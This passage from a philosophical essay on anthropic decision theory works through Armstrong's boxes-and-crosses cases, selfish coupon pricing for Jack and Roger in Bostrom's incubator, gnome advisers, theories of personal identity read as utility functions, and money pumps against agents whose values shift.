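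The arithmetic works, but it's hard to see why an agent should take half the credit for a cross that it made alone and that only it values. Sharing credit makes more sense for a joint product. Armstrong said that the intuition behind the method seemed suspect in this case, and that one could get similar results without the self-indication assumption. He still tended to prefer the method because, if identical copies later received different inputs, an agent that didn't use the self-indication assumption would change its probabilities for the worlds in response to irrelevant information. He also noticed that if boxes are the right answer here, the presumptuous philosopher seems wrong to accept his bets, which is the reverse of what the proto-agent case suggested.

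### Two agents, or one agent in two places

Another commenter proposed a formula that gives Armstrong's answers to all of these cases without any halving. The agent chooses the decision D with the highest value of

Σ P(W) · U(W, D)

where the sum runs over the worlds W. P(W) is the probability of W before the agent takes its own existence into account, and U(W, D) is the utility that each agent in W receives if they all choose D. When agents value only their own shapes, each agent in world 2 gets 2 from making a cross, so crosses score 2 and boxes 2.5. The formula uses one agent's utility for each world, so a world with two agents counts no more than a world with one. This is the choice Armstrong made by halving, so the fact that both methods recommend boxes is not independent support for boxes.

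A critic asked how the formula differed from ordinary expected utility. The formula's author replied that it could handle several agents with different utility functions. The critic also thought that P should depend on D, because an agent's decision can affect how likely its situation is. This happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor's forecast determines what the agent sees. It doesn't happen with boxes and crosses, because the shape an agent makes doesn't affect which world exists.

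His more serious objection was that the problem was not well defined. He didn't understand what it meant for an agent to value only the shape it had made "itself" when there were two identical agents. He thought it was better to describe world 2 as containing one agent that controls the world from two places. He said there was little point in comparing solutions to a problem that was not clearly stated.

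The formula's author replied that the problem was completely clear, since someone could build it. One could put two hungry agents in separate rooms in a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules) and have each choose a snack and eat it. He said the description didn't have to include any link between their decisions, because that could be worked out from the set-up in the usual way. If the critic's formalism couldn't handle this, the problem was with the formalism. He asked whether the critic had also given up the ability to discuss the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

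The critic said he hadn't, because each player in the prisoner's dilemma knows where it is and what it will get. But the same difficulty might arise if the players were identical and were stipulated to get different utilities. He argued that identical agents can't have different utilities in any sense that matters to a decision, because the definition of utility is part of the decision problem and the decision problem is part of the agent. He compared this to a lottery, where people decide whether to buy a ticket by the value of the lottery to them, not by the value of the result, which they can't know yet. Calling both values "utility" confuses them. He said he understood the world that the snack example described, but not the decision problem the agents were supposed to solve.

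The snack example shows that there is a fact about who eats what, but not what an agent should maximise when it doesn't know which world it is in. The critic has a point here, because one could run the same automaton and score the results either per world or per agent. His claim about identical agents having different utilities matters less. Both agents in world 2 eat the same kind of snack and get the same utility from it, so the difficulty is comparing world 2 with world 1. Armstrong (2011) later put a similar condition on his own approach, writing that a few principles are enough to decide many such problems "once the decision problem is fully specified".

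If there really is just one agent in world 2, that agent made both shapes, and the problem becomes one of the easy ones. The agent should make crosses if a second cross is worth as much as the first, and boxes if a second is worth nothing. Reducing Suffering's *anthropics without reference classes* takes a similar view, and recommends thinking of oneself as the collection of all one's copies at once. It argues that this lets one use ordinary prior probabilities and almost no anthropic reasoning. But one still has to decide how much two snacks are worth to the collection.

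### Forgetting one's own utility function

The formula's author noticed that it matched his solution to an earlier problem by Armstrong, about agents who forget their utility functions. This didn't surprise him, because agents that value only what they make have indexical values, so each agent's utility function depends on which one it is. Call the rooms in world 2 A and B. The agent in A values the shape in A, the agent in B values the shape in B, and the agent in world 1 values the only shape there. If an agent doesn't know which of the three it is, one could therefore say it has forgotten which utility function is its own.

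Such an agent could add the three functions, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one. If it gives 1/2 to the function from world 1 and 1/4 to each of the others, it will make a box. If it gives 1/3 to each of the three, it will make a cross. So this approach doesn't settle whether Armstrong was right to halve the utilities.

The critic thought that an agent can't be uncertain about which decision problem it is solving, but that it can have a utility function that is hard to work out. For example, its utility might equal U₁ if some complicated statement Q is true, and U₂ otherwise. The agent then has a single utility function and is uncertain only about Q. He said that this method didn't extend to several agents, and the boxes and crosses case shows why. The method can handle uncertainty about which world is real if Q is "world 1 exists". But it can't handle uncertainty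 about which room one is in, because both agents live in the same world, and any statement about it that avoids words like "I" and "here" has the same truth value for both.

Adding utility functions together also requires a common scale. Doubling every number in a utility function does not change the preferences it represents. Suppose an agent has forgotten whether it prefers tea or coffee, and thinks each is equally likely. If the tea drinker's function gives 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, and the coffee drinker's does the reverse, the agent will be indifferent. Multiplying the tea drinker's numbers by ten will make the agent choose tea, although a tea drinker's preferences are the same as before. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) describe this problem in *Loudness*, pointing out that "maximise expected utility" is not a well-defined instruction for an agent uncertain about its preferences, unless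 it has more information.

Armstrong's halving is a change of scale of this kind. An agent that knew it was in world 2 would prefer a cross to a box whether a cross was worth 2 or 1. The change matters only to an agent that might also be in world 1. Armstrong stipulates that the 5 and the 2 start on the same scale, but an agent that had really forgotten its values couldn't assume this.

One proposed way to set the scales is to adjust each function so that the best policy beats a random one by the same amount in all of them. In world 1, a random choice is worth 3.5 on average and a box is worth 1.5 more. In world 2, a random choice is worth 1 on average and a cross is worth 1 more. After rescaling, boxes and crosses tie if the two worlds get equal weight, and they would still tie if a box in world 1 were worth 500. This stops a function from dominating just because its numbers are large, but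 it discards information if the numbers were already comparable. In more complicated problems, it may also be unclear what counts as a random policy.

In another discussion, about how two AI systems with different goals might merge, a participant said he had first proposed his method for Armstrong's problem of not knowing which utility function one has. The merged system would maximise a weighted sum of the two original functions, with weights drawn at random from a distribution the two systems had agreed on. He wanted random weights because of cases like one where the two functions compete for a dollar. With unequal fixed weights, all the money goes to the function with the larger weight, and with equal weights every split is equally good. Random weights give each function a chance of getting the dollar, so the systems can bargain over the odds.

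### Deleting one agent before it acts

Armstrong's last case adds a step in world 2. After the two agents have decided what to make, but before they make it, one of them, chosen at random, disappears. The survivor makes two shapes. If the agents value shapes regardless of who makes them, crosses are still better, by 3 to 2.5, because world 2 still ends up with two shapes.

Armstrong sees two possible meanings of an agent caring only about its own shapes. The agent might want it to be true that "I, myself will have created a shape". Such an agent has an even chance of surviving in world 2 and will make two shapes if it does. Crosses are therefore worth ½ · 4 = 2 to it in that world, the same as when nobody disappeared, and Armstrong concludes that it should make boxes.

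Alternatively, the agent might want "the thread of my future experience" to contain someone who will have created a shape. Both agents in world 2 can see the survivor as continuing their own thread, so each can count on two shapes. Crosses are then worth 4 in world 2, so they are the better choice, by 3 to 2.5.

The table compares these results with a thirder's.

| What the agent values | Worlds weighted equally: cross, box | Thirder: cross, box |
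|---|---|---|
| Its own shape, nobody disappears | 2, 2.5 | 2, 5/3 |
| Shapes that "I, myself" make | 2, 2.5 | 2, 5/3 |
| Shapes made by someone in its future experience | 3, 2.5 | 10/3, 5/3 |

The two versions with a deletion are physically identical, and the agents in them have the same information. The versions differ only in whether the agent that disappears counts the survivor's shapes as its own. If that agent agreed with Parfit, it could count them as its own without believing that it will become the survivor.

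A thirder makes crosses in both versions, but if she thinks in terms of future experience, she gives world 2 too much weight by the standard of total value. She would still make crosses if a box in world 1 were worth 9, because she would value crosses at 10/3 and boxes at 3. But the expected total value is 3 for crosses and 4.5 for boxes. The same double counting led Beauty to pay 4/5 for the coupon.

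## Jack and Roger: two ways of being selfish about a coupon

When one of two agents was about to disappear, the right shape to make depended on whether it counted the survivor as itself. A similar question changes what a selfish person should pay for Beauty's coupon in Bostrom's incubator, where the whole difference is a single number.

Suppose that if the coin lands tails, the incubator creates two people, Jack and Roger, in separate, identical rooms. If it lands heads, the incubator creates only one of them, with an even chance of either. Neither knows his own name or whether the other exists. Each person created can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails, at a price of x. Jack and Roger think exactly alike, so they will make the same choice.

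So there is a 1/4 chance that only Jack exists, a 1/4 chance that only Roger does, and a 1/2 chance that both do. The case is symmetrical, so we only need to work out what Jack should want.

Suppose Jack cares about what happens to Jack and is indifferent to any world he isn't in. Buying is then worth

¼ · (−x) + ¼ · 0 + ½ · (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

to him, which is positive as long as x is below 2/3.

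Now suppose that when Jack is missing from a world, he counts anyone identical to him as himself. He sees no real difference between a world with only Jack in it and one with only Roger. Either way, there is one person with his mind, holding a worthless coupon. Buying is then worth

¼ · (−x) + ¼ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = 0.5 − x

so he should pay no more than 1/2. On tails he still wants only his own winnings, as before.

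| World | Probability | Buying, if Jack values only Jack | Buying, if an identical person can stand in for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

Refusing the coupon has zero utility in every row, so the two utility functions differ only in the value of buying when Roger is alone. Armstrong calls the attitude that leads to 2/3 "physical selfishness" and the one that leads to 1/2 "psychological selfishness". Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for tails, so a physically selfish Jack and a psychologically selfish Jack can agree about the coin.

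Prices between these are possible too. If Jack minds Roger's loss k times as much as his own, buying is worth 0.5 − (3 + k)x/4, and he would pay at most 2/(3 + k). Someone who minded Roger's loss half as much as his own, because Roger is so similar to him, would pay up to 4/7.

### Treating selfish people as averagers

Before he distinguished two kinds of selfishness, Armstrong (2011) argued in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* that selfish agents should decide as average utilitarians do. An average utilitarian wants the highest average welfare among the people who exist. If everyone buys, the average is −x on heads and 1 − x on tails, and each selfish person gets the same amounts. Average utilitarians should pay up to 1/2, so selfish people should too, by an axiom he called "isomorphic decisions", an early form of his principle of irrelevant inside details.

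A commenter called Manfred looked for a case in which this went wrong. Suppose the machine tosses two coins. If the first lands tails, it creates one person, however the second lands. If the first lands heads, it creates one person if the second also lands heads, and nobody otherwise. As in the original case, three people might exist, and buying would cost one of them x and gain each of the others 1 − x. But now no two of them can exist in the same world. An average utilitarian will pay up to 2/3, because buying gains 1 − x in two of the three equally likely worlds that contain anyone.

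Armstrong replied by restricting the axiom to cases where the possible worlds are the same and contain the same numbers of people. This rules out Manfred's example, but it doesn't explain why a selfish person should lower his price because there is somebody in the next room.

Armstrong later identified that his argument had relied on the fact that replacing everybody's average-utilitarian values with selfish ones would not change the utility that existing people got. But it could change how they valued worlds in which they did not exist, and he hadn't considered those.

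### An adviser in every room

Beluga introduced those worlds in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a LessWrong post that defends a price of 2/3. Beluga began with a benevolent creator that can build into the people it makes a maximum price they will pay for the coupon. If those people care about total welfare, the creator can share their goal and will choose 2/3. If they care about average welfare, it can share that goal too and will choose 1/2. It can't share the goals of selfish people, because those goals conflict.

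Beluga therefore put a gnome in each of two cells before the coin toss. When a person appears in its cell, the gnome adopts that person's goals and advises them. A person is certain to appear there on tails and has an even chance of appearing on heads. By ordinary updating, a gnome that sees someone should raise its credence in tails to 2/3, and so advise a selfish person to pay up to 2/3 for the coupon. Halfers and thirders should agree on the gnome's credence, because the gnome would have existed however the coin landed.

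This argument has a problem. If the same gnome knows that the other gnome will give matching advice, it will tell a total utilitarian to pay up to 4/5 and an average utilitarian up to 2/3. Both prices are higher than the benevolent creator would choose, and the 4/5 looks like the old mistake of counting the second copy twice.

Beluga's solution was to have the gnomes decide on their advice before the toss. If the people will be utilitarians, the gnomes can already care about total or average welfare, whichever cell ends up empty, so the prices return to 2/3 and 1/2 respectively. A gnome whose person will be selfish has no one to care about if its cell stays empty. That leaves three equally likely possibilities in which someone appears, two of them with tails, so the price for a selfish person is still 2/3.

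Another LessWrong user, lackofcheese, in *All of lackofcheese's Comments + Replies*, compared two gnomes to show where the 4/5 had come from. One cares about the total money in both cells. The other cares about that total only if there is a person in its own cell. If everyone buys, the results are worth

¼ · (−x) + ¼ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

to the gnome that always cares, and

¼ · 0 + ¼ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.25x

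to the one that cares only when it has company. Their limits are 2/3 and 4/5. So 4/5 is the right price for a gnome with those particular values, but an ordinary total utilitarian shouldn't take its advice. The advice would suit someone who wanted everybody to gain, but only in worlds that contained him. That is an odd thing to want, though it isn't a mistake in arithmetic.

If Jack is physically selfish, the most he will pay also rises with the number of people. Suppose the machine makes nine people on tails and one of those nine, chosen at random, on heads. The chance that Jack is alone is then 1/18, so if he values only Jack, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − x/18 to him and he will pay up to 9/10. If he is psychologically selfish, his limit is still 1/2. Beluga acknowledged that physically selfish people would bet at extreme odds on a very large universe, as the presumptuous philosopher does,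 but didn't think this counted for much against the argument.

### Does adding the gnomes change the case?

Armstrong objected to gnomes "making current decisions based on their future values". Before the toss, a gnome awaiting a selfish person has no goal of its own, but Beluga's argument bases what the gnome should advise now on the goal it may acquire later.

He suggested a repair himself, in which each gnome wants money for person X from the start. X is whoever appears in the gnome's room, or something irrelevant to the experiment if nobody does. He calculated the price as 2/3 again, which he said seemed to support Beluga. In Beluga's simpler version, the gnome just wants as much money as possible in its cell. Only the person inside can change that amount, by buying coupons and winning on them, so the gnome wants what a selfish occupant would want and its values never change.

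Armstrong still doubted that adding gnomes left the original problem unchanged. He was suspicious of the gnome that never sees anyone, so he tested its influence by replacing the gnomes with people. The machine now always creates two people, but on heads one of them can't gain or lose anything. Average utilitarians who buy then face an average loss of only x/2 on heads, because the loss is averaged over two people, so they will pay up to 2/3 instead of 1/2. Armstrong took this as a sign that having the same number of gnomes on heads and tails was affecting the answer. Beluga replied that an extra person obviously matters to someone who averages over people, whereas the gnomes' welfare did not count.

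Armstrong also considered a machine that creates gnomes only in occupied rooms, and he thought the argument would then give 1/2. In another variation, the gnome in the empty room hates the person in the other one. Its pleasure at that person's loss would cancel the loss felt by the gnome advising that person, so the gnomes would recommend any price up to £1. A commenter suggested a gnome that adopts the values of the nearest person, wherever they are. On heads, both gnomes would then care about the same person's loss, so the price would be 1/2.

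Except in the case with gnomes only in occupied rooms, these gnomes differ only in how they value the other person's loss when their own cell is empty. Gnomes who are indifferent to the loss arrive at a price of 2/3, those who share it at 1/2, and those who enjoy it at 1. These are the numbers one could put in the middle row of Jack's table.

Beluga added the condition that a selfish person should follow a gnome's advice only if the gnome shares his values when he exists and is indifferent when he doesn't. This excludes the hateful gnome and the one that sides with the nearest person. The condition is sensible if Jack is indifferent to worlds without him. But it assumes that he should be indifferent, so it can't be used to show this.

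A different argument of Armstrong's for 1/2 rests on the same assumption. In it, he treats selfishness as an equal mixture of total utilitarianism and hatred. Someone who hates the other person wants to gain money and equally wants the other to lose it. On tails, his own win and the other's cancel out, so he has no reason to buy. Averaging his utilities with a total utilitarian's gives −x on heads and 1 − x on tails, so the price is 1/2.

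Beluga pointed out that this depends on how the hater feels about worlds he isn't in. If he is glad when Roger is alone and loses money, that pleasure balances his own loss when he is alone, and his average gain from buying is zero at any price. Mixing his values with a total utilitarian's then gives 0.5 − 0.75x, the same value that buying has for a physically selfish agent. Armstrong kept the mixture in his later paper, but only as a description of psychological selfishness.

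### Where ordinary selfishness runs out

In 2014 Armstrong published a longer answer. He accepted that the calculation leading to 2/3 was sound, and said that lackofcheese's refinement had made the gnomes unnecessary. But he thought the argument was persuasive partly because it used names. "I, Jack, don't care about worlds without Jack" sounds natural, but the people in the original problem had no names and could just as well have been given labels such as 1 and 2.

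Without the names, a selfish person might wonder why it should matter which of two identical people is alone in the room. Armstrong asked whether we would treat a friend differently if someone told us that the friend was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed.

He concluded that it was pointless to argue over which attitude was truly selfish. Ordinarily, a selfish person expects to have one line of successors who change slowly over time, and cares about their happiness and not other people's. That tells us what he wants only in worlds where he has one such line. It is part of a utility function, and one can extend it in different ways to worlds with copies or with nobody but Roger. The functions in Jack's table are two extensions of the same ordinary selfishness. (The physically selfish function also needs a fixed score for worlds without Jack. Zero will do here because he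 can't affect whether he exists.)

Armstrong gives an evolutionary explanation for why we never had to choose. A gene benefits if the person who carries it today looks after the person who will carry it tomorrow. In humans, those two have always shared a body and most of their memories, so nobody needed to know whether selfishness was about the body or the memories.

A commenter objected that disagreement about how to extend a concept doesn't show that there is no best answer. For example, two early humans who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may disagree about whether a penguin is one. The commenter is right that some extensions of a concept can be more natural than others. But even if everyone agreed on the best use of the word "selfish", Jack might find that he did mind about Roger's loss, or that he didn't, and that should determine what he pays.

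A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* proposed defining selfishness as caring about the welfare of a particular individual, including counterfactual instances of that individual. The commenter thought that a reflectively consistent agent, meaning one that has no reason by its own standards to change its design, could have such values. But this definition leaves Jack with the same choice, because the price is 1/2 if Roger alone is a counterfactual instance of Jack and 2/3 if he is somebody else.

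Armstrong's later paper includes both attitudes. Physical selfishness gives half the expected value that total utilitarianism does, 0.5 − 0.75x against 1 − 1.5x. This difference in scale doesn't affect the price, but it matters to someone with mixed motives. A person who adds an average utilitarian's values to a total utilitarian's will pay up to 3/5, while one who adds them to a physically selfish person's will pay only up to 4/7, because the selfish values count for less in the sum.

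### Reading theories of identity as utility functions

Philosophers have long argued about what makes someone the same person over time. Armstrong suggests turning each theory of personal identity into a utility function, so that an agent cares about another being's welfare if and only if that being is the same person as the agent under the theory. We can then work out what someone who holds a theory should do without first deciding which theory is true.

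On psychological theories of identity, a future person is me if they inherit my memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for thought. Someone who cares about himself in this sense would happily use a teleporter that scanned him, built a copy elsewhere and destroyed the original. Armstrong associates this view with the price of 1/2. The match is imperfect because Roger inherits nothing from Jack, and they are alike only because the machine made them that way. To get 1/2, Jack has to value whoever in a world is most like him, which goes beyond valuing those who continue his mental life.

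On bodily theories, a future person is me if they have my body or are the same living organism. Roger has a different body, so someone with these values is indifferent to a world that contains only Roger and will pay up to 2/3. Such a person might not want to use the teleporter. Armstrong notes that "I value only this body" is incomplete because it doesn't specify how far into the future the concern extends. In the extreme case, someone who valued none of his successors could jump off a cliff believing that someone else would hit the ground. Armstrong thinks that even a selfish agent must value some sufficiently close future version of itself, because otherwise it would hardly count as making decisions.

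On another view, the non-branching view, a single successor would be me but neither of two would be. Armstrong finds this slightly ridiculous but notes that it still expresses clear preferences. The incubator case can't show the effect of these preferences, because the people in it have no earlier selves. Suppose instead that researchers will copy a woman overnight if a coin lands tails, and that she must decide this evening whether her successors will buy the coupon. If the coin lands heads, her one successor loses the price of the coupon. If it lands tails, two people each win, but by her standards neither of them is her, so she should refuse to pay anything for it.

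According to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory, I am whichever future person continues me most closely, so whether someone is me can depend on who else exists. Armstrong applies a related idea to Jack, who values himself if he exists and otherwise values Roger, the person who most closely resembles him. This gives the numbers in the right-hand column of the table and a price of 1/2.

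To make the idea more appealing, Armstrong imagines that someone's future self joins a religion he now thinks is silly. Most people would still regard that future self as themselves and might grudgingly help him. But if there were also a duplicate who had lived in a way they approved of, many would decide that the duplicate was their true self and help only the duplicate.

lackofcheese was suspicious of this rule. It doesn't settle what to do if two people resemble you equally, and it is strange to care about people like you only in worlds where you don't exist. If anything, one would expect to care about them in worlds where one does. Armstrong answered that there was no "should" about it, because he was describing a set of values. lackofcheese replied that one still has to explain why a human, and not just an agent someone had built for the purpose, might reason like this, but agreed that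 the closest continuer idea has some intuitive appeal.

Values can also come in degrees. A person might care less about successors further in the future, or give partial weight to the interests of people similar to them, as in the case where Roger's loss counts for half.

Armstrong thinks some old puzzles about identity disappear on this approach. In one, a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers being a lawyer but nothing about being a student. If memory determines identity, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. This is a contradiction if "is" means identity, but there is no contradiction in the student and the lawyer each caring about all three while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer.

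He treats punishment the same way. When a man has forgotten a crime, a court that wants to deter crime can ask whether the criminal cared about keeping his later self out of prison, rather than whether the two are the same person. If he did care, punishing the later self gives people like him a reason to obey the law. Courts might now accept amnesia as an excuse because it is so difficult and dangerous to cause on purpose, but that could change if people learned to erase their own memories.

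Armstrong eventually came to think that we should infer identity from preferences. On this view, all Jack needs to know to price the coupon is how much he cares about Roger, and he can decide that without first discovering whether Roger is really him.

### When somebody tells him his name

An egoist can also arrive at 1/2 without caring about a world that has only Roger in it. Playing devil's advocate, Beluga imagined one who refuses to identify with anyone who might have been in his cell if the coin had landed differently. This egoist would pay in counterfactual mugging, because the person who gains from his payment shares a past with him, but the possible people in the incubator have no shared past. On tails, the other person would pay and win exactly what he does, and he doesn't care whether that person exists. He therefore thinks he should decide like an average utilitarian and pay at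 most 1/2.

lackofcheese replied that the egoist must still decide how much to care about each person he might turn out to be. On tails there are two of them, and he can either add up their gains or average them. Adding leads to 2/3 and averaging to 1/2. (Adding isn't the same as being altruistic towards one's copies, because someone who adds would stop caring about the other person as soon as he knew which one he was.) Both seemed to lackofcheese to deserve the name "selfish", but averaging has a strange consequence.

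Suppose the coupon costs 55p. Someone who doesn't know his name, and who averages over everyone he might be, sees an even chance of losing 55p or gaining 45p, so he refuses to buy it. If he then learns that he is Jack, he can rule out the world with only Roger in it. The world with both people is now twice as likely as the world with only Jack, so he expects to gain ⅔ · 45p − ⅓ · 55p, or about 12p, and he wants to buy. He would also want to buy if he learned that he was Roger. So he refused the coupon even though he knew that he was either Jack or Roger, and that he would want it once he learned which.

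lackofcheese thought that this left him open to a Dutch book, and it is easy to construct one. Before he hears his name, he will sell someone a coupon for 55p, because he thinks it is worth 50p. Afterwards he will buy one back for 65p, because he now values it at nearly 67p. The coupons cancel out, and he has lost 10p whoever he is and however the coin landed.

Armstrong first replied that the problem would go away if Jack took into account that his decision and Roger's were linked. He thought the person seemed strange only because he was following a naive form of causal decision theory, and that a ticket that pays only the other copy could make someone who pays 2/3 look similarly strange. lackofcheese disagreed about the ticket, arguing that if the decisions are linked, each person should buy it whether or not he knows his name, because the other will then buy one that pays him.

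Armstrong also suggested replacing the ticket with something both people would enjoy, such as a film. He thought someone who pays 2/3 would count the benefit twice before finding out who he was. lackofcheese wasn't convinced this was a paradox either, because each could reason that if he hadn't put on the film, the other wouldn't have done so for him.

lackofcheese also did not think that linked decisions could excuse refusing to buy at 55p. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent's sacrifice benefits it in a world that might have been real, but refusing at 55p benefits nobody. Jack would want both of them to buy at 55p, and would have wanted the same if he had turned out to be Roger.

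Whether this is right depends on whether Jack cares what happens in the world where Roger is alone. If he is psychologically selfish, he does. Suppose he has learned his name and thinks his choice is linked to the one Roger would make after learning his own. If Jack buys at 55p, Roger would also buy in the world where he is alone, and would lose 55p. Counting that loss at its original probability, Jack still values buying at 0.5 − x. He therefore refuses at 55p both before and after he learns his name, and no one can make money from him by telling him his name. So Armstrong's reply works for the Jack in the right-hand column of the table.

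It does not work for the averaging egoist, who doesn't care about Roger's loss in a world without him. Armstrong came to agree that something was wrong with this egoist's values. He averages over the people he might be, like someone who pays 1/2, but ignores worlds in which he doesn't exist, like someone who pays 2/3. On heads he gives full weight to an even chance of being Jack or Roger, although by his own account only one of those worlds matters to him. Armstrong doubted that any utility function over worlds could represent this. Correcting it by giving the even chance half weight leads back to physical selfishness, with a price of 2/3.

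lackofcheese pointed out that the self-sampling assumption makes the same combination, since it also excludes worlds where one doesn't exist. Armstrong was happy to accept that the assumption was incoherent if so. It was the reason he had stopped using anthropic probabilities, and one could still pay 1/2 by having the right values.

Armstrong also gave an example in favour of averaging. A person whose mind runs on a computer is about to eat a chocolate bar, stub her toe and then play a difficult but interesting game. Several computers will run identical copies of this experience, and their number may change from moment to moment without her being able to tell. He asked whether she should pay to have more of them running during the chocolate and fewer during the stubbed toe. If she would rather keep her money, she is averaging over her copies. lackofcheese thought she should pay if the copies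 were distinguishable, found the case of indistinguishable copies harder, and remained sceptical of averaging in general.

The objection from learning one's name therefore rules out one way of arriving at 1/2, but it does not rule out psychological selfishness. The defence of psychological selfishness does, however, work only if Jack's and Roger's choices stay linked after they learn their names. They then have different information and might not reason the same way. If Jack thinks he can buy at 55p without Roger doing the same in the world where Roger is alone, he has no reason to refuse.

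## Room 1: learning which copy you are changes what you want

Jack's price for a coupon could change when he heard his name, because the name ruled out the world with only Roger in it. Wei Dai asked Armstrong about news that rules out no world. In this version of the incubator, the machine always puts someone in Room 1, and puts someone in Room 2 only if the coin lands tails. The coupon, unlike the earlier ones, pays £1 on heads. If a selfish woman learns that she is in Room 1, how much should she pay for it?

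Armstrong found that the answer depends on when she works it out. At the time, he still thought selfish people should decide as average utilitarians do. Suppose she doesn't yet know her room, and is considering whether to buy at a price of x if she turns out to be in Room 1. On heads she is certainly in Room 1 and gains 1 − x. On tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2, where she would pay nothing, so she counts the cost as x/2. The plan is worth

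½(1 − x) − ½ · x/2 = ½(1 − 3x/2)

and she would commit to it at any price below 2/3. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she is sure to pay the full price on tails. Buying is then worth

½(1 − x) − ½ · x = ½(1 − 2x)

and she wants the coupon only below 1/2.

### What the news changes

The coin has a probability of 1/2 in both sums, so she hasn't changed her mind about how it landed. Information normally rules out some possibilities and leaves the relative weights of the others alone. That is a reason to doubt that she has only gained information, even though she always wanted money for herself and now knows which copy that is.

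Before the news, a selfish halfer gives 1/2 to being the woman in the heads world and 1/4 to being each of the women in the tails world. When she hears "Room 1", she rules out being the woman in Room 2. Heads is now twice as likely as tails, so she will pay up to 2/3, as she would have planned. A selfish thirder gives each of the three possibilities 1/3. She would plan to pay up to 1/2 in Room 1, and after ruling out Room 2 she still would.

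Armstrong's selfish woman starts with the halfer's weights. When she hears "Room 1", the quarter weight on Room 2 moves to Room 1 instead of disappearing. Her utility in the tails world was the average of two women's utilities, and now it is only one woman's. Armstrong therefore says that the announcement changes her utility as well as her information. An average utilitarian who hears it keeps her price at 2/3, because she still spreads the loss in Room 1 over two people.

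| | Limit she would plan for Room 1 | Limit once she knows she is there |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish halfer who updates normally | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish thirder | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average utilitarian | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Armstrong's selfish woman | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A selfish double halfer's price would also go from 2/3 to 1/2, because her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she learns her room. So we can't tell from the prices alone whether a person's credences or her values have shifted. In Armstrong's theory, the values must have shifted, because the theory uses no credences about which room one is in.

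Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes such an agent. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Designs that avoid the inconsistency appear in the discussion of the choice between one unit for me and two for my copy.

### Paying to commit, then paying to get out

Armstrong noted that a woman who abandons her plan is "possibly money-pumpable", meaning that someone could trade with her repeatedly and take her money each time. Such a scheme is easy to construct with a coupon that costs 60p.

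Before she knows her room, a commitment to buy the coupon in Room 1 is worth 5p to her (half of the 40p she would gain on heads, minus half of the 30p she counts as her loss on tails). A seller offers to bind her to this purchase for a 2p fee, and she accepts. He then tells her that she is in Room 1. By her new standard the contract is worth minus 10p, because she has an even chance of gaining 40p or losing 60p. He offers to cancel it for 5p, and she accepts. She has lost 7p and has no coupon, whichever way the coin landed. If there is a woman in Room 2, she has lost the 2p fee.

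This works only under four conditions. The contract must be binding, or she would have no reason to pay for her release. The seller must offer to cancel it whether the coin lands heads or tails, because otherwise she could learn something about the coin from the offer. She must not expect the second offer, or she would know that she was never going to buy the coupon and wouldn't pay 2p for the contract. Finally, she must regard both fees as her own losses, which is hard to deny here because the same woman pays them in the same room a few minutes apart.

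The scheme shows that her two prices are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Suppose the women keep their contracts through 100 runs, with 50 heads. Those in Room 1 gain 40p fifty times and lose 60p fifty times, for a total loss of £10. The contract looks attractive beforehand only because the woman averages within each world, which halves the loss on tails. With more people in the tails world, the loss shrinks further. If the machine made nine people on tails, she would commit to paying up to 90p in Room 1 for a coupon that she would value at 50p once there. A woman whose limit was 50p all along would be just as safe from the seller.

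### Adam, Eve and their descendants

The principle of anthropic diachronic consistency doesn't forbid the woman's change of price, because her preferences have changed. But Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, also pointed out that an agent unable to bind itself does badly in cases like Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver would take a starving man to town for a reward. Both are selfish and can see that the man will have no reason to pay once he arrives, so the driver leaves him behind.

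It is less clear that an agent should be bound by a choice it made before it knew who it was. Armstrong explored this using Bostrom's story of Adam and Eve, the first two humans. If they have children, they will eventually have trillions of trillions of descendants. Under the self-sampling assumption, it would then be extremely unlikely for them to be the first two people. Adam and Eve should therefore be almost certain that they won't have children, even if they have sex. They try to exploit this by firmly intending to have sex unless an edible animal wanders into their cave.

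Armstrong turns the story into a decision problem by giving everyone selfish values and introducing two coupons. One pays Adam and Eve £1 if they have no descendants, and the other pays them £1 if they have 10²⁴. The chance of pregnancy is 50%, so if Adam and Eve know who they are from the start, they value the coupons equally and the paradox doesn't arise.

Suppose that everyone starts life as a fully rational baby who knows what the possible worlds are like but not who it is. In the world without descendants, the baby must be Adam or Eve, so the first coupon is worth £1 to it there. In the other world, it has only 2 chances in 2 + 10²⁴ of being one of them. It therefore values the first coupon about 5 × 10²³ times as much as the second. If babies can't make binding commitments, Adam will go back to valuing the coupons equally when he finds out who he is. If they can, he will keep trading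 at the baby's ratio for the rest of his life, even though he knows that he is Adam and that the odds are even.

An average utilitarian would use the baby's ratio at every stage, because £1 for Adam raises the average far more when there are only two people. Armstrong concluded that the change of mind comes from selfishness. He thought Adam should stick to his commitment if others could profit from his inconsistency, but found it less obvious that he should if nobody could.

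There might be another reason to keep to the ratio. Armstrong considered people who had never been in this state of ignorance but followed the commitments they would have made in it. If selfish people all did this, they could agree on how to divide goods without threats or bargaining. This is a reason to want a shared rule, but it would matter little to an Adam who had nobody to bargain with.

### Ninety-nine people who hear the truth

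Dai thought the problem was the price of 1/2, and he tried to show this with a case that involves no copies. An experimenter takes 100 people off the street and tosses a coin. He tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other the opposite. You hear "heads". If you are selfish, how much would you pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads?

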